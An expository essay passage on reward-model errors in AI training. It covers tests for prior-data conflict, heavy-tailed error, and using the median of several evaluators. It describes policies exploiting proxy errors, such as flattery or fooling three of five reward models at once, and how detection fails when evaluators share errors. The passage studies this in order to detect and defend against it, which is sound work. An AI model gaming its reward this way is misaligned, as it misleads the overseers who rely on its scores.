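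How much this matters depends on where the estimate is wrong. If the designer of the reward model that is unreliable on 10% of outputs thinks the figure is 0.1%, her estimated value curve peaks at a score of about 5, where she expects a true value of 2.3 but the actual expected value is 0.40. Both figures imply nearly the same true values for ordinary scores, so her mistake is hard to see until she starts selecting for high scores. In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) found the same pattern in the Bayesian inferences they studied, which are fairly insensitive to the choice of prior as long as prior and data agree, but may lose that robustness when the two conflict.

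### Checking for conflict

This designer could have noticed the problem from the scores. About 70% of batches of 100 outputs contain a score above 6, but only about 1.3% would if just 0.1% of outputs were unreliable.

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian can work out how probable each possible observation is, by averaging the likelihood over the prior. This is the *prior predictive* distribution. The test asks how much probability it gives to observations at least as improbable as the one that occurred. For a normal prior with mean μ and variance σ², and a normal error with variance τ², the answer is

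2 · (1 − Φ(|x − μ| / √(σ² + τ²))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the nurse whose thermometer reads 41 °C, the distance is 4 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives about one in 65 million. Something in her model is wrong.

The test doesn't identify what is wrong. Evans and Moshonov tell analysts to test the model of the measurements first and to look for a conflict with the prior only if that model passes. With many measurements of one quantity, their scatter can expose a faulty instrument. A single reading has no scatter, so the nurse can't tell a bad thermometer from a real fever. A deterministic reward model has the same problem, because scoring the same text again repeats the same error.

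Selection also changes what counts as surprising. Suppose value and error are both standard normal, so scores have a variance of 2. The chance that a single output scores above 4.6 is about 0.0006. But the highest of 1,000 such scores averages almost exactly 4.6, so a designer who applied the ordinary test to her winner would raise an alarm over a perfectly normal search. She should use the chance that the highest of n scores exceeds t,

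1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance for one output. For t = 4.6 and n = 1,000 this is 44%. For a top score of 12 it is about 10⁻¹⁴, and she can be sure that her model of the scores is wrong. To have a false alarm in 1% of searches, she would set the threshold at about 6.0 for 1,000 candidates and 7.9 for a million.

Training has no fixed number of candidates, but KL divergence can be used instead of that number. If base scores are normal with variance s², no policy at a divergence of d nats can raise the average score by more than s√(2d). With a variance of 2 and a divergence of 0.15 nats, the limit is 0.77. The earlier policy that put 1% of its outputs above a score of 1,000 raised the average by 15 at that divergence. A designer who assumed that base scores were normal and saw this increase should therefore stop the run, even if every output she has read so far looks fine.

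#### False alarms and silence

A policy that achieves high value honestly would set off the same alarm. A score of 12 could come from a value of 12 and no error, or from a value of 0 and an error of 12, and the test uses only the sum. More accurate scoring makes honest success more alarming still. Evans and Moshonov show that, as measurements accumulate, the result of the test approaches

2 · (1 − Φ(|θ* − μ| / σ)),

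where θ* is the true value. The measurement error has dropped out. Evans and Jang (2011), in *A limit result for the prior predictive*, prove more generally that the limit measures how surprising the true value is under the prior. A statistician wants exactly that, because a true value far out in the prior's tail means the prior was a poor one. But the designer's prior is the distribution of value under the base policy, and the purpose of training is to leave it behind. If a policy learns to solve problems that the base policy solved once in a million attempts, a good test will report a conflict.

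The test can also fail to flag exploitation of the proxy. In the flattery example, one in ten of the base policy's outputs scores 10, so another output with that score is no surprise. The policy that always flatters produces more of these outputs than the base policy, but a policy that always gave excellent answers would produce just as many, so their frequency doesn't distinguish flattery from excellence. A designer can therefore use the test to choose outputs to grade by the true standard, but she will also need to grade some unsurprising ones.

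### Using several evaluators

A nurse who doubts a reading of 41 would fetch a second thermometer. This makes sense under the theory of heavy tails, because the credences of sources that agree add up. For example, a prior might have credence 9 and observations with Cauchy errors credence 2 each. Four observations that agree with one another but lie far from the prior have a combined credence of 8, so in the limit the posterior rejects them. A fifth that agrees with them raises the total to 10, and the posterior rejects the prior instead.

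To see why, let D be the distance between the prior's centre and the cluster of observations. If the true value is near the prior's centre, all k observations have errors of about D, and the probability density of this is proportional to D^(−2k). If the true value is near the observations, the prior density there is proportional to D^(−9). Apart from constants, the odds in favour of the observations are therefore D^(2k−9). At D = 100, the odds are 1 to 100 with four observations and 100 to 1 with five. Although each evaluator is unreliable, five independent errors of the same size are less likely than one exceptional answer.

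Most developers would simply combine the scores into one number, and the way they do it matters. Averaging several scores may seem like a way to thin a heavy tail, since averages tend towards a normal distribution. In the far tail they don't. If each evaluator's chance of an error above x falls as x^(−a), an average of k errors exceeds x mainly when a single one exceeds kx, which has a chance of about

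k · (kx)^(−a) = k^(1−a) · x^(−a).

Averaging leaves the tail exponent at a and makes extreme errors rarer only by a constant factor, which is 25 for five evaluators with a = 3. With Cauchy errors, where a = 1, averaging doesn't help.

The median of 2k + 1 errors, by contrast, exceeds x only if at least k + 1 of them do, so the probability that it exceeds x falls as x^(−a(k+1)). With five evaluators, the exponent is three times that for a single evaluator. The table gives approximate probabilities for a = 3, assuming each evaluator's error exceeds x with probability exactly x⁻³.

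| Size of error exceeded | One evaluator | Average of five | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Taking the median of five evaluators' scores can change the outcome completely. Suppose the chance of a true value above x falls as x⁻⁵. With one evaluator, or the average of five, the error tail is heavier than the true-value tail by more than one power of x, so the average true value of extreme scorers returns to the base policy's average. The median's error tail falls as x⁻⁹, which is thinner than the true-value tail, so an extreme median score almost always reflects an extreme true value. Taking the lowest of the five scores would thin the upper error tail even more, but then a single low score could rule out an excellent answer.

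### Errors that evaluators share

All of this assumes that the evaluators err independently. Reward models trained on comparisons by similar people probably don't, because those people tend to like length, confidence and flattery. Each evaluator's error can be split into a shared part and a private part. Neither an average nor a median removes the shared part, since it shifts all the scores together.

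The median loses most of its advantage if evaluators share even a small fraction of their extreme errors. Suppose that in the table's example, one extreme error in a hundred affects all five evaluators at once. The chance that the median exceeds 10 is then about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times what it was without sharing. The median still makes extreme errors about 100 times rarer than a single evaluator does, but this factor no longer grows with the size of the error, because the exponent has gone back to 3. Summing credences fails for the same reason. Five Cauchy evaluators that make one common mistake have a combined credence of 2, so an analyst who credited them with 10 would abandon a sound prior.

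Correlation also limits how much averaging reduces ordinary errors. If evaluators' errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, averaging five evaluators' scores reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by just under 50%.

Errors shared across outputs are harmless. Smith and Winkler observed that the optimizer's curse weakens when the errors on different options are positively correlated, and that it vanishes between two equally good options if both estimates are always too high or too low together. The designer is concerned instead with errors that several evaluators share about particular answers.

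Gui and colleagues found six failures, all on the same set of Python problems, which gives some reason to expect such mistakes. If the failures had been spread at random among the 65 combinations of model and task, the chance of all six landing on one task would have been about one in 10,000. So the weakness is at least partly common to the models. But the models may have overrated different wrong programs, in which case a median could still have helped.

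A designer can test whether two reward models share errors by using problems with known right and wrong answers, as Yano and colleagues did to measure the spread of errors. If the models' scores for the wrong answers to a problem rise and fall together, they share errors. She should check the highest scores separately, because two models can score mediocre answers differently and still both overrate the same rare answer. If the correlation is high, adding a different kind of evaluator, such as a program that runs the code, will probably help more than adding another reward model.

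This measurement again covers only the answers that the designer samples. Training on the median removes most of the reward for fooling one evaluator, so a policy gains mainly by fooling at least three of the five together. Errors that looked independent on the base policy's answers may not be independent on the trained policy's answers, so she would have to repeat the measurement during training.
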